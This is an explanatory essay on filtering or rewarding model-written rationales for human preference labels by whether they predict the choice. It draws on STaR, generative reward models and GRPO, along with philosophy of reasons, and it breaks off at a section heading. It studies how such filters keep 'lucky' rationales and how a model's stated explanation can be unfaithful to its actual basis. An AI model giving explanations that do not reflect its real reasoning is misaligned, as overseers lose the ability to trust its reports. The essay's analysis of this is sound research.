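# Model-written explanations of human choices, kept because they predicted the choice: faithful or lucky?

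## How explanations are selected by whether they predict the choice

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program picks one. A model explains why somebody preferred one thing to another in the same way, and the explanation may or may not match the person's reasons. Developers can rarely check, because they seldom know those reasons. They usually know what the person chose, so they often keep an explanation, or reward the model for it, when it predicts that choice. An *outcome filter* is any procedure that keeps or rewards explanations only because they predict the choice.

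Suppose Dana has spilled red wine on a blue tablecloth and asks a chatbot what to do. The chatbot shows her two replies and asks which she prefers. Reply A tells her, in three short lines, to blot the stain, cover it with salt and rinse it with cold water. Reply B recommends hydrogen peroxide mixed with dish soap and explains at some length why the mixture works. Dana picks A only because she has salt in the kitchen and no peroxide in the house.

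The company behind the chatbot stores her question, the two replies and the letter A. That letter is a *preference label*, a record of which option a person preferred. Later a model receives the question and both replies, but not the label, and writes four rationales. A *rationale* is a text, by a model or a person, that gives reasons for a choice. Each rationale ends with a prediction of which reply she preferred.

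| Rationale | What it offers as the reason | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | Reply A is three lines long and easy to follow. | A |
| Cupboard | Reply A needs only salt and water, which she has; Reply B calls for peroxide, which she may not have. | A |
| Color | Peroxide could bleach a blue tablecloth, and salt will not. | A |
| Strength | Reply A needs only what she has at home, but Reply B will remove more of the stain. | B |

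An outcome filter keeps the first three rationales, but only the cupboard rationale gives Dana's reason. The brevity and color rationales are sensible but have nothing to do with why she chose as she did. The filter drops the strength rationale, even though it mentions the factor that decided her choice.

### Why developers want the reasons in writing

Developers collect labels like Dana's mostly to train a *reward model*, a second model that stands in for people's judgment while the chatbot itself is in training. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, describe the ordinary kind. It gives each reply a single score r, and the scores fix the probability that a person prefers A to B:

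P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If Reply A scores one point above Reply B, the predicted chance that Dana picks A is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the labels, but it doesn't produce any reasons for the choices.

A *generative reward model* writes a critique comparing two replies and then predicts which one people prefer. In the usual format, which *EnGRICH* (2026) follows, the model receives the conversation and both replies but not the human's choice.

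Developers have models write explanations partly to make their predictions more accurate. When Mahan and colleagues prompted a small Llama model to name the better reply outright, it matched 52.25% of the labels in one test set, barely better than chance. With written reasoning first and a majority vote over 32 attempts, it matched 67.75%. Developers also want to use the explanations. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, work with image generators. Training these against a score alone can raise the score while the pictures get visibly worse. A written critique can describe the defect, and their system turns such critiques into revised instructions for the next attempt. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, want a readable description of what a particular user likes, partly because users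 may be unable to put their own preferences into words.

Uses like these depend on the reasons being right. A developer who believed the brevity rationale would shorten the chatbot's replies, but it would still recommend peroxide to Dana.

### Keeping the rationales that end in the right choice

The simplest outcome filter samples rationales from a model that doesn't know the choice and throws away those that end in the wrong one. Its best-known source is Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner". They were after better answers to arithmetic and commonsense questions, and human preferences did not come into it. They had plenty of questions with known answers and almost no worked reasoning, so they let the model write its own, starting from a handful of examples (ten, for the commonsense questions). The whole loop fits in a few lines:

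```
M ← original model
repeat until accuracy stops improving:
    kept ← empty list
    for each question x with known answer y:
        from x, let M write a rationale r and an answer a
        if a = y:
            add (x, r, y) to kept
        else:
            from x plus the hint "y is correct",
                let M write a new rationale r2 and answer a2
            if a2 = y:
                add (x, r2, y) to kept, leaving out the hint
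    M ← original model, trained further on kept
```

Each round restarts from the original model to avoid overfitting. The loop rests on the stated assumption that rationales leading to right answers are better than rationales leading to wrong ones. On a commonsense test with five options per question, the model trained this way reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 60.0% for the same model trained to give answers directly.

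Mahan and colleagues applied the loop to preference labels. Instead of answering a question with a rationale, the model writes a comparison of two replies, and its verdict is checked against the preference label. One of their variants trains only on comparisons that reach the correct label. Another also uses the failures, pairing a comparison that reached the label with one that missed it and training the model to favor the first.

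Ryan and colleagues apply the filter to one user at a time. Their model reads the user's question and two replies, explains which reply this user might prefer and why, and makes a prediction. They discard wrong predictions along with their explanations. The model has no information about the user at this stage, and they call its reasoning "purely speculation". They repeat the procedure ten times on different subsets of the user's choices, keep the batch that best predicts some further choices by the same user, and have a model write a persona from it. A user typically supplies between 5 and 15 choices in total. They use the term "preference attribution" for the problem that a label records which reply a user picked, but not whether the reason was the content, the style or something else.

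### Telling the model the choice first

The `else` branch of the loop is a second form of outcome filter. Zelikman and colleagues added it because a model learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong. They marked the right option in the prompt and asked the model for reasons. For example, when the question was where you put your grapes just before checking out, the prompt had "CORRECT" beside "grocery cart". If the new rationale ended in that answer, they added it to the training data without the hint, as if the model had reached the answer unaided. They called this step "rationalization". An *outcome-conditioned rationale* is one written by a model that already knew the choice.

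Ordinary sampling draws a rationale r from p(r | x), the model's distribution given only the question x, while outcome-conditioned sampling draws it from p(r | x, y), where y is the answer. For Dana, that means asking the model why she picked A, and a competent model can always give reasons.

A check usually follows. In *RationalRewards*, a large "teacher" model compares two images under a prompt that includes the line "Hint: human preference is:" followed by the label. It justifies a score for each image on up to four aspects and names a winner on each. The teacher then receives the rationale without the hint and has to recover the label from it. About 72% of rationales pass. Wang and colleagues define a valid rationale as one that contains enough information to predict the preference, and they say explicitly that it "explains" the preference in this sense. The brevity, cupboard and color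 rationales are all valid explanations of Dana's choice by that definition.

*Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to conversation, where there are far too many possible utterances to sample until one matches. A model that has read the person's actual utterance writes four candidate rationales, under instructions not to give the utterance away. A second step tries to reconstruct the utterance from the context and each rationale, and keeps the rationale that gives the closest reconstruction. For example, if a customer in a cafe orders orange juice, "I like orange juice" is a better rationale than "I was feeling thirsty" because it points specifically to the juice, while thirst would explain ordering water at least as well.

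An explanation selected because it predicted the choice is better at predicting, but it may not give the person's actual reason. A customer might have ordered juice because the coffee machine was broken, even if the selected explanation gives a different reason. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that success at reconstruction does not establish that a rationale recovers the person's true reasoning.

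### Rewarding the prediction

In the third form, reinforcement learning, the model writes a rationale and a prediction and receives a reward. Training makes rewarded texts more probable but discards nothing outright. For a generative reward model, *S2J* (2025) defines the reward as 1 if the predicted label equals the human's and 0 otherwise. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of training as the mainstream approach. Researchers have also used it to train a model that explains people's choices between gambles.

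The common algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It samples a group of texts for the same question and compares each text's reward with the group average:

advantage of text i = (reward of text i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Dana's four rationales receive rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the three that predicted A each get an advantage of about +0.58, and the strength rationale gets about −1.73. Training then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the tokens in texts with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens in texts with a negative advantage less probable.

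Every token in a text gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a decisive step, a mistaken step or an opening pleasantry. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) derive this in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*. The reward arrives only at the end and the baseline is one number for the whole group, so a token's position in the text doesn't affect the calculation. In the example, the remark about bleach gets the same credit as the remark about peroxide Dana doesn't own. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) points out that when a text goes wrong late, training penalizes the good steps before the error as heavily as the bad ones after it. The sentence in the strength rationale saying that Reply A needs only what Dana has at home is correct, but it gets an advantage of −1.73 like the rest of the text.

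Some of this averages out over many examples. A stock phrase that appears equally often in right and wrong predictions becomes more likely about as often as it becomes less likely. Over thousands of labels, training favors whatever tends to come before a correct prediction, which is why the method can improve accuracy. But a line of argument can tend to come before correct predictions without being anyone's reason for choosing, and the reward contains no term for the difference. If all four rationales had ended in A, every advantage would have been zero. Mishra and colleagues show that such a group contributes nothing to training, and this holds however much the four texts differ in quality.

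### Right answers with bad reasons

Zelikman and colleagues acknowledged that their filter could keep bad rationales. In arithmetic, they noted, a mistake in the working almost always produces a wrong sum, so checking the sum catches most mistakes. But on a five-option question, a model that picks at random is right about 20% of the time, whatever it writes beforehand. Their appendix collects rationales that reached the correct option through poor reasoning. One question asked where a small dog was likely to be barking up after a squirrel ran home. The model wrote: "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree." In another, a man waits for his wife to arrive from France, and the correct answer is a train station. A model that had seen hints during training wrote that people wait for flights at airports, then concluded that he was at the train station.

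The paper also tested more random sampling, to get more right answers into the training data. This produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and on arithmetic the written working degenerated into nonsense. The paper concludes by warning that binary decisions "yield many poor rationales" and leaves open how to filter out bad reasoning there. A choice between two replies is a binary decision, so an explanation that led to a random guess would pass the filter half the time.

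A rationale can also sound reasonable and be wrong. In an example from Wang, Wang and colleagues, a generative reward model compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It rates both as factually correct and picks A for its structure. In the human critique, A is better because B contains historical errors. The model's choice matches the human label, so its critique earns full reward despite missing the errors. Several groups have since measured how common such cases are.

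Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, put the underlying problem in one line of algebra. Write π(r, v | x) for the probability that a model, given the pair x, produces rationale r and verdict v, and let v* be the human's choice. The expected reward on that pair is

Σ_r π(r, v* | x) = π(v* | x)

Summing over every possible rationale leaves only the probability of the right verdict. One model might always write the brevity rationale about Dana, while another always writes the cupboard rationale. If each reaches the right verdict, A, nine times out of ten, both receive an average reward of 0.9, so training on the reward doesn't favor the second model over the first.

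All three forms of the filter check only whether an explanation predicts the choice, not whether it gives the person's reasons. In Dana's case, we know which of the explanations that passed is right because the example stipulates it. With a real person, we have only the recorded choice and a set of explanations that all predict it, and we don't know whether any of them states why the person chose as they did.

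## What counts as a real reason, a faithful explanation and a lucky one

There can be several true explanations of why Dana picked Reply A. Salt will not bleach a blue tablecloth, which is a good reason to pick A whether or not she thought of it. She based her choice on having salt and no peroxide. If she had no peroxide because she skipped the pharmacy on Saturday, that also helps explain her choice, even though she did not think about the missed trip when she chose.

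The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes three kinds of reason. A *justifying* reason is a fact that counts in favor of an action. A *motivating* reason is a consideration that the person took to favor the action, and acted on. An *explanatory* reason is a fact that explains why the person acted, whether or not they had it in mind. A government might have a good reason to tax sugary drinks, that the tax will reduce child obesity, but pass it because a few ministers hold stock in a maker of low-sugar drinks. In Shakespeare's play, Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. Nothing justifies the killing. His motivating reason is her infidelity, which never happened. His belief that she was unfaithful and his jealousy both explain why he killed her.

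A rationale is *faithful to the person* if it states what in fact led the person to choose as they did, even if the person was mistaken, as Othello was. Suppose Dana had forgotten a bottle of peroxide behind her flour and chose as she did because she believed she had none. A rationale saying that she had none would be false, but it would still identify the belief that led to her choice. Faithfulness doesn't depend on the merits of the option either. A model that compares two replies point by point produces justifying reasons, and the person may have acted on none of them.

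### Having a reason and acting on it

Dana may also like short answers, and she can see that Reply A is short. She then has a second reason to pick A, and she does pick it, but still not because it is short.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson made this gap the center of "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a 1963 paper that opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). A person can have a reason and do what it recommends, he wrote, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". The argument has four steps:

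1. A reason for an action consists of a favorable attitude and a belief. For example, someone wants to lose weight and believes that exercise will do it.
2. She can have both, and exercise, without exercising for that reason. She may go to the gym to see a friend.
3. So an explanation has to say more than that she had the reason *and* exercised. It has to say that she exercised *because* she had the reason.
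4. The best account anyone has of that "because" is that the reason caused the action.

Step 4 was the controversial one. Many philosophers at the time were convinced that reasons could not cause anything, and *Reasons, actions, and the will* mainly credits Davidson with overturning that consensus. The causal theory still has opponents. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* argues that a causal theory can explain why someone acted on one reason rather than another only by adding that one reason was motivationally stronger, which people who reject causal theories can also say.

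*Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004) gives a well-known counterexample, from Davidson's own later work, to the idea that causing the action is enough. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His want and belief caused the loosening, but he never chose to let go. A reason has to cause the action in the right way, and it is hard to spell out what the right way is.

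We can judge rationales without settling the dispute over what the "because" consists of. An outcome filter already has a problem at step 2, since the brevity rationale passes whether or not Dana picked A because it was short.

Davidson also doubted that reasons could yield accurate predictive laws. The consideration that looks afterward like *the* reason was often one of many at the time, and a theory that predicted choices would have to weigh them all against each other. So a rationale can identify what moved somebody and still predict badly. The strength rationale is roughly such a case, because it included the fact that Reply A needs only what Dana has at home but gave more weight to getting the stain out.

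### Whether there is one "real" reason

Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, thinks that psychologists conflate different things when they talk about a person's "real reason", a phrase that suggests a single hidden thing that research could uncover. He calls a consideration that a person acts on an *agential reason*, which is close to the encyclopedia's motivating reason. He distinguishes this from whatever explains why the person took that consideration to be a reason.

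His example is Professor Moody, who believes he grades essays purely on merit but whose grades depend on his mood. On a bad day, he finds a reference pedestrian that he might have found imaginative on a better day. His mood explains why he saw the essay as he did, but the reason he acted on was that the reference was pedestrian. Sandis makes the same point with a cow. It makes sense to say "the reason for the cow's death was BSE" (mad cow disease), but not "the cow's reason for dying was BSE." Likewise, in a well-known experiment, shoppers favored the rightmost of several identical pairs of stockings. Position may have been *the* reason a shopper took that pair without being *her* reason for taking it.

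The difference can matter morally and legally. In another of Sandis's cases, Frank hires Arno over Maureen because he believes Arno types faster. The belief is false, and it comes from a gender bias Frank is unaware of. Sandis accepts that the bias affected what Frank did but denies that it was the consideration Frank acted on. He thinks that what someone acted on could affect, for instance, whether an act counts as a hate crime.

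Sandis allows that people sometimes give idle reasons. By his test, a stated reason is idle if the person would have done the same thing no matter what they took their reason to be. He argues that a shopper's belief that a fancily packaged detergent is better is not idle, because the packaging sells the detergent only by creating that belief. That seems right for one study he discusses, in which housewives used identical detergent from three different boxes for weeks and reported that the detergent from one box had ruined their clothes. It is less obvious for the stockings. If a shopper reaches for the rightmost pair and decides that it is softer only when somebody asks why she chose it, her belief about its softness played no part in the choice. Sandis says the data confirm that position acts by changing beliefs, but choices would shift toward the right whether the belief came before the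 choice or after it.

Even so, he is right that there are two questions. "She thought this pair was softer" and "it was the rightmost pair" can both be true of one purchase. A rationale needs to make clear which question it answers, because anyone who marks it right or wrong needs to know. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, likewise argues that before crediting a model with explaining a decision, researchers should say what the explanation is meant to get right, such as a preference, a rule or the information the person attended to.

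### Convincing is not the same as faithful

Two terms from separate research on explaining a *model's* decisions are useful here. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Its simplest example of plausibility without faithfulness is a component that is trained on explanations written by people and writes an explanation after the model has decided. The result will sound like a person explaining, but nothing in the component's training guarantees that the text matches what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge might read such an explanation beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and take it for the model's reasoning.

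An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to show what its answer depended on. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using the system would do better with the highlights than without them, because highlighted punctuation indicates a wrong answer. But by design, the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached any answer.

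They conclude that nobody should assess faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks good, because such ratings measure plausibility. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. They also want researchers to stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates the process it describes and leaves something out, so it is more useful to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given purpose.

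One assumption they find behind existing tests of faithfulness is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They don't judge whether it is sound. If it held for people, outcome filters would be safe, at least with enough data, because a rationale that matched every choice someone made would have to share that person's reasoning. But it plainly fails for a handful of choices. Dana and her neighbor can both pick Reply A, Dana because of the salt and her neighbor because of the three short lines.

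### Faithful to the person, faithful to the model

When a model writes a rationale about Dana and then predicts her choice, Dana's decision and the model's prediction are separate processes. A rationale is *faithful to the model* if it describes what actually led the model to its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition covers only this kind of faithfulness. Wang points out that a rationale could be faithful to the model and still contain nothing true about how the person decided.

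The table gives an example of each combination. In three of the cells, the model actually bases its prediction on length and picks the shorter reply, whatever explanation it writes.

| | Faithful to the model | Not faithful to the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful to Dana** | The model writes the cupboard rationale, and it predicted A because of the ingredients. | The model writes the cupboard rationale, but it predicted A because A is shorter. |
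| **Not faithful to Dana** | The model writes the brevity rationale, and it predicted A because A is shorter. | The model writes the color rationale, but it predicted A because A is shorter. |

A rationale can be faithful to the person without being faithful to the model (top right cell), or the reverse (bottom left). All four cases end in A and pass an outcome filter. All four rationales are also plausible, since a reader who has seen only the question and the two replies would have no reason to object to any of them.

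The two mixed cells cause different problems. In the top right, a developer reads a correct account of Dana and wrongly concludes that the model uses what people have at home. The next user has everything the longer reply calls for and nothing the shorter one calls for, and the model's prediction for that user is wrong. In the bottom left, the developer correctly learns that the model goes by length, which is useful, but would be mistaken to tell the chatbot team that Dana does too. Researchers can test whether a rationale is faithful to the model, for example by altering it and seeing whether the prediction changes, but passing that test doesn't show that the rationale is true of Dana.

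### What makes a rationale lucky

A *lucky rationale* correctly predicts a person's choice but does not state their reasons. Similarly, *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) showed that a belief can be true and well supported without being knowledge.

In Edmund Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. His belief is true and he has strong evidence for it, but it is true because of the coins in his own pocket, while his evidence was about Jones.

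The brevity rationale has the same structure: Dana chooses by length, Reply A is shorter, therefore Dana will pick A. The first step is false, but the second is true, and the conclusion is true because of the salt in her kitchen. As in Smith's case, anyone who checks only the conclusion will miss the false step.

A "lucky" explanation predicts the choice but gives the wrong reason for it, and it can do so reliably. Suppose short replies usually call for fewer supplies, and many people choose based on supplies. A model that always gave brevity as the reason would predict those people's choices well across thousands of cases, but all of those explanations would be lucky. A model that guessed between two replies would be right only half the time, yet an outcome filter treats a single success from either model the same.

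The definition also leaves out the luck of a model guessing someone's reason correctly. The model that wrote the cupboard rationale had seen only Dana's question and the two replies, so it was guessing about what she had at home. It guessed correctly, and the rationale is faithful to Dana because it states her reason.

A counterfactual test helps to tell faithful rationales from lucky ones. It keeps the person's reasons fixed and changes the facts that bear on them. We treat each rationale as a claim about what Dana goes by, apply that claim to the altered situation, and check whether it still matches her choice. The test keeps her reasons fixed because changing what she cares about would make every rationale fail, including the faithful ones. If Dana had cared only about getting the stain out and had picked B, the cupboard rationale would have wrongly predicted A, even though it is faithful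 to the choice she actually made.

| Altered situation | Dana picks | Brevity leads to | Cupboard leads to | Color leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has peroxide and dish soap but no salt | B | A | B | A |
| Reply A runs to a page and Reply B to three lines | A | B | A | A |
| The tablecloth is white | A | A | A | no prediction |

The cupboard rationale matches her choice in every row. The brevity rationale fails in the first two rows, and the color rationale fails in the first and third. Each change exposes only some of the lucky rationales, though. Changing only the length of the replies would expose the brevity rationale but not the color rationale. The test is only as good as the list of rival reasons behind it, and for a real person, somebody has to find out what belongs in the second column.

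### Cases that strain the definitions

People often have more than one reason for a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who vacuums early in the morning both because there will be no time later and because it will annoy an inconsiderate neighbor. Suppose that either the supplies or the length would have been enough for Dana to choose Reply A. She would still pick A if she had peroxide in her cupboard, because A is shorter, and she would still pick A if it were long, because of the salt. If we applied the counterfactual test by changing one thing at a time, we would conclude that neither reason mattered. We can avoid this by removing one reason and then varying the other. When the two replies are equally long, her choice depends on the supplies. A rationale that gives only one of her two reasons is partly faithful, so Jacovi and Goldberg's preference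 for degrees of faithfulness is more sensible here than a yes-or-no verdict.

That case differs from one in which a person has two reasons and acts on only one of them. Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles, wanting to save him pain and also wanting him out of the way. The poisoner may sincerely but wrongly believe that mercy was the motive. If either motive would have been enough on its own, a test that removes one at a time gives the same results as it did for Dana, so it can't distinguish the reason the person acted on from the one they had but didn't act on. Telling them apart would take evidence about how the person reached the decision.

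Sometimes people choose without weighing any considerations. A person who goes to the hospital every Tuesday may go this Tuesday out of habit, and a user who always clicks the first reply may never have compared the two. If Dana clicked the first reply out of habit, every rationale in the earlier list that ended in A would be lucky, including the one about the cupboard. The faithful rationale would be "she picked the reply that came first", which gives a cause but not a reason she would recognize as hers. A model asked for her reasons is unlikely to offer this explanation. Swapping the order of the replies would show whether it is right.

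Reasons that form while someone is explaining a choice are harder still. In experiments on *choice blindness*, researchers secretly swap the option a person chose for another, and many people fail to notice and give reasons for the option they did not pick. In *Refining our Understanding of Choice Blindness*, Robert Davies discusses two interpretations. The first is that people's choices are generally not based on the reasons they give, so *confabulation*, sincerely giving reasons that did not produce one's choice, is the norm. The second is that formulating reasons changes the preference, so the reasons fit the preference a person ends up with and not the one they started with. Davies is not satisfied with either, because sweeping claims that stating reasons distorts attitudes go beyond the studies behind them, and neither interpretation clearly explains the sizable minority who notice the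 swap.

*Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping* (2015) also rejects the usual view that confabulation misreports an earlier state of mind. If people do form some reasons by stating them, whether an explanation is faithful depends on when the choice was made. Suppose someone asks Dana why she picked A, and she answers that salt won't bleach the cloth, which she hadn't considered when she chose. The next time she spills something, she checks for bleach. The color rationale is faithful to this second choice, though it was only lucky for the first. Her own account of the first choice is no more faithful than the model's, which is a problem for anyone who judges explanations by whether they match people's stated reasons.

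Many models predict how a crowd divides, not what one person does. Suppose 700 of 1,000 people pick A, of whom 400 go by what they have at home and 300 go by length. The explanation "people prefer short replies" then doesn't state any one person's reason, but it can still be right or wrong about the mix of reasons behind the 70%. Wang counts such a mix, with its different types of decision maker, among the possible targets of an explanation. If the two replies were made equally long, and the people who go by length then divided evenly, the share picking A would fall to 55%. An account with the correct mix of reasons would predict that fall, while one that attributed all 700 choices to brevity would predict 35%, although both gave 70% before the change.

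### Whether accurate prediction is all one should ask

There is a respectable tradition on which most of these distinctions are unnecessary. The economist Milton Friedman gave it its classic statement in 1953, in "The Methodology of Positive Economics". In outline, he argued:

1. A theory is there to predict things that nobody has yet observed, within the class of phenomena it is meant to cover.
2. A good theory explains much by little. It leaves out most of the circumstances, so its assumptions are never literally true.
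3. What matters about an assumption is therefore whether it is a good enough approximation for the purpose at hand.
4. The only way to find that out is to see whether the theory predicts accurately enough.
5. So asking whether the assumptions are true is not a separate test of the theory.

Friedman's best-known illustration is an expert billiard player. One could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he makes them *as if* he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls and could do the calculations in his head. Nobody thinks he does, but that doesn't make the predictions less accurate. Similarly, one could say that Dana chose as if she went by length. If that predicts what people like her choose, then on the "as if" view the explanation isn't defective, even if it is "lucky".

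Hausman (2012), in *Why Look Under the Hood?*, answers with a parody of steps 4 and 5. In the parody, a good used car is one that drives safely, economically and comfortably, so the only test of a used car is to drive it, and anything a buyer finds by opening the hood is irrelevant. The inference fails because a buyer wants to know how the car will run next winter, and a test drive this afternoon can't show that. Hausman thinks theories are in the same position, because people use them as guides in new circumstances.

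The brevity and cupboard rationales both predict the choice Dana made, and they would make the same prediction whenever the shorter reply also called for fewer supplies. Their predictions would differ if a short reply needed peroxide. The earlier record of choices would not have shown which rationale to trust.

Friedman had part of an answer to this. He insisted that specifying where a theory works, and finding its limits, is part of the science. The simple formula for falling bodies is accurate for a compact ball dropped from a roof but very inaccurate for a feather. An "as if" theorist can therefore reply that the brevity rationale has a limited range, which further predictions will reveal. That is fair, but it makes the view much more demanding than an outcome filter. Friedman wanted theories tested against new facts, and a filter that keeps a rationale because it matched a recorded choice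 hasn't done that. *Held-out choices*, which developers keep back from selection and training, are an improvement, but if short replies need fewer supplies in those as well, the two rationales will still predict the same choices.

The remaining disagreement is about accounts whose predictions would match under every condition anyone could arrange. A strict follower of Friedman would choose between them only by simplicity or convenience. Someone who wants to know Dana's reasons would say there is still a fact about whether she thought of her cupboard or counted the lines. With only one label for one pair of replies, we are far from having to settle that disagreement, because other conditions are still untested.

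Wang accepts the prediction-first view as long as its supporters claim only to predict choices, not to explain them. How much the difference matters depends on the use. A company that only wants to know which of two replies its present users will pick can use the prediction and ignore the rationale. But if it rewrites the replies based on the rationale, it changes the conditions under which the prediction was accurate.

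## How much a correct prediction shows about the explanation

How far a match with the recorded choice should raise anyone's confidence in a rationale depends on three numbers:

- p, the share of the model's rationales that are faithful to the person
- a, the chance that a faithful rationale predicts the person's choice
- b, the chance that an unfaithful one does

Suppose a model writes 100 rationales for choices like Dana's. Thirty are faithful (p = 0.3), and 27 of those predict the right choice (a = 0.9). The other seventy are unfaithful, and 42 of those predict the right choice too (b = 0.6). An outcome filter keeps 69 rationales, of which 27, or about 39%, are faithful. In general:

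faithful share of survivors = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The filter raised the faithful share from 30% to 39%, so most of the explanations it keeps are still lucky. The chance that a faithful explanation predicts the choice, a, is below 1 because of cases like the strength rationale. The chance that an unfaithful one does, b, is well above zero because wrong reasons often favor the same reply as the right one.

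The effect is easier to see in odds, the number of faithful rationales for each unfaithful one. They start at 30 to 70 and end at 27 to 42:

odds after = odds before × a/b

If unfaithful rationales do no better than a blind guess between two replies, they predict the choice half the time. Keeping only the rationales that predicted correctly can then at most double the odds that a rationale is faithful, even if faithful ones are always right. That would raise the faithful share from 30% to 46%. If both kinds predict equally well, the filter leaves the share unchanged. If faithful rationales predict 55% of choices and unfaithful ones 70%, the filter lowers the faithful share from 30% to 25%.

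A wrong prediction can be much better evidence about whether an explanation is faithful than a right one. In the example, only three of the 31 rationales the filter discards are faithful.

The developer sees only that 69 of the 100 passed. That count could come from a model with no faithful rationales, if b were 0.69, or from one with 69 faithful rationales that always predict correctly and 31 unfaithful ones that never do. None of the rationales that passed would be faithful in the first case, and all of them would be in the second.

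Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, measured a filter about this weak. They gave Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023, yes/no questions that take several facts to answer. It got 59% right. GPT-4, given the relevant facts, judged the reasoning valid in only 19% of those correct answers. The study measured valid reasoning rather than faithfulness, but the same algebra applies. If valid reasoning always led to the right answer, about 11% of all the solutions had valid reasoning, and the rest were right about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Keeping only the correct answers would then have raised the valid share from 11% to 19%.

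When a question has many possible answers, guessing rarely works and b is small, which is why Wang and colleagues regard a correct answer in mathematics as strong evidence of sound reasoning. Even there, b isn't zero. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) collects correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. One solution finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks only for the absolute value. In another, the model assumes without proof that a triangle is equilateral, and the triangle with the largest area happens to be equilateral.

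The same arithmetic applies to a single step inside a rationale. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) multiplies the probability that the reasoning is sound at a given step by the chance of reaching the observed outcome from there, and does the same for flawed reasoning. A right answer can come from reasoning that stayed sound or from reasoning that went wrong and recovered, so the easier it is to recover, the weaker a right answer is as evidence against an error.

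### Several choices by the same person

A rationale read as a claim about what Dana goes by also makes predictions about her other choices. If it has to match k of them, and the matches are independent, the odds are multiplied by (a/b)^k. With the same numbers as before:

| Choices matched | Faithful survivors | Unfaithful survivors | Faithful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.0 | 42.0 | 39.1% |
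| 2 | 24.3 | 25.2 | 49.1% |
| 5 | 17.7 | 5.4 | 76.5% |
| 10 | 10.5 | 0.4 | 96.1% |

This is a large improvement, although by the fifth choice the filter has also thrown out 12 of the 30 faithful rationales. The calculation assumes that Dana decides on the same basis each time and that, within both the faithful and the unfaithful group, success on one choice doesn't make a rationale any more likely to succeed on the next.

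That second assumption is usually wrong. Suppose half of the unfaithful rationales cite length. In Dana's choices so far, the shorter reply has always needed fewer supplies, so these rationales match 90% of the time, as the faithful ones do. The other half cite a friendly tone, which mostly goes with longer replies, and match only 30% of the time. The average is still b = 0.6, and after one choice the faithful share is still 39%. But after five choices it is 46% instead of 76.5%, and it never gets past 46.2%. By then nearly all the tone rationales are gone, and more choices in which the shorter reply also needs fewer supplies can't show which of the two matters to Dana.

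Reinforcement learning depends on the same numbers. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, analyze training that rewards only the final answer. They ask about correct reasoning, not faithfulness to a person, but their derivation carries over. For large groups of samples, the average advantages under GRPO are:

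faithful rationales: (1 − p)(a − b)/σ

unfaithful rationales: −p(a − b)/σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With p = 0.3, a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, the averages are about +0.45 for faithful rationales and −0.19 for the others, so training makes faithful rationales more common. This holds only if a is greater than b. Wen and colleagues assume it is, because models have absorbed strong logical habits from their training text. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail, and that training may then reinforce bad reasoning.

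The assumption is safer in mathematics, where logic connects sound working to the right answer, than it is here, where nothing comparable connects Dana's cupboard to the letter A. Even when a is greater than b on average, the rationales about length get the same +0.45 as the faithful ones, because they match just as often. Training would remove the rationales about tone and then make no further progress, with more than half of the rationales still citing length.

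In a mathematics experiment, Wen and colleagues trained one model and used another to check its reasoning. After 180 training steps, the trained model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. The share of correct answers that had sound reasoning rose steadily throughout training.

### Trying again until something passes

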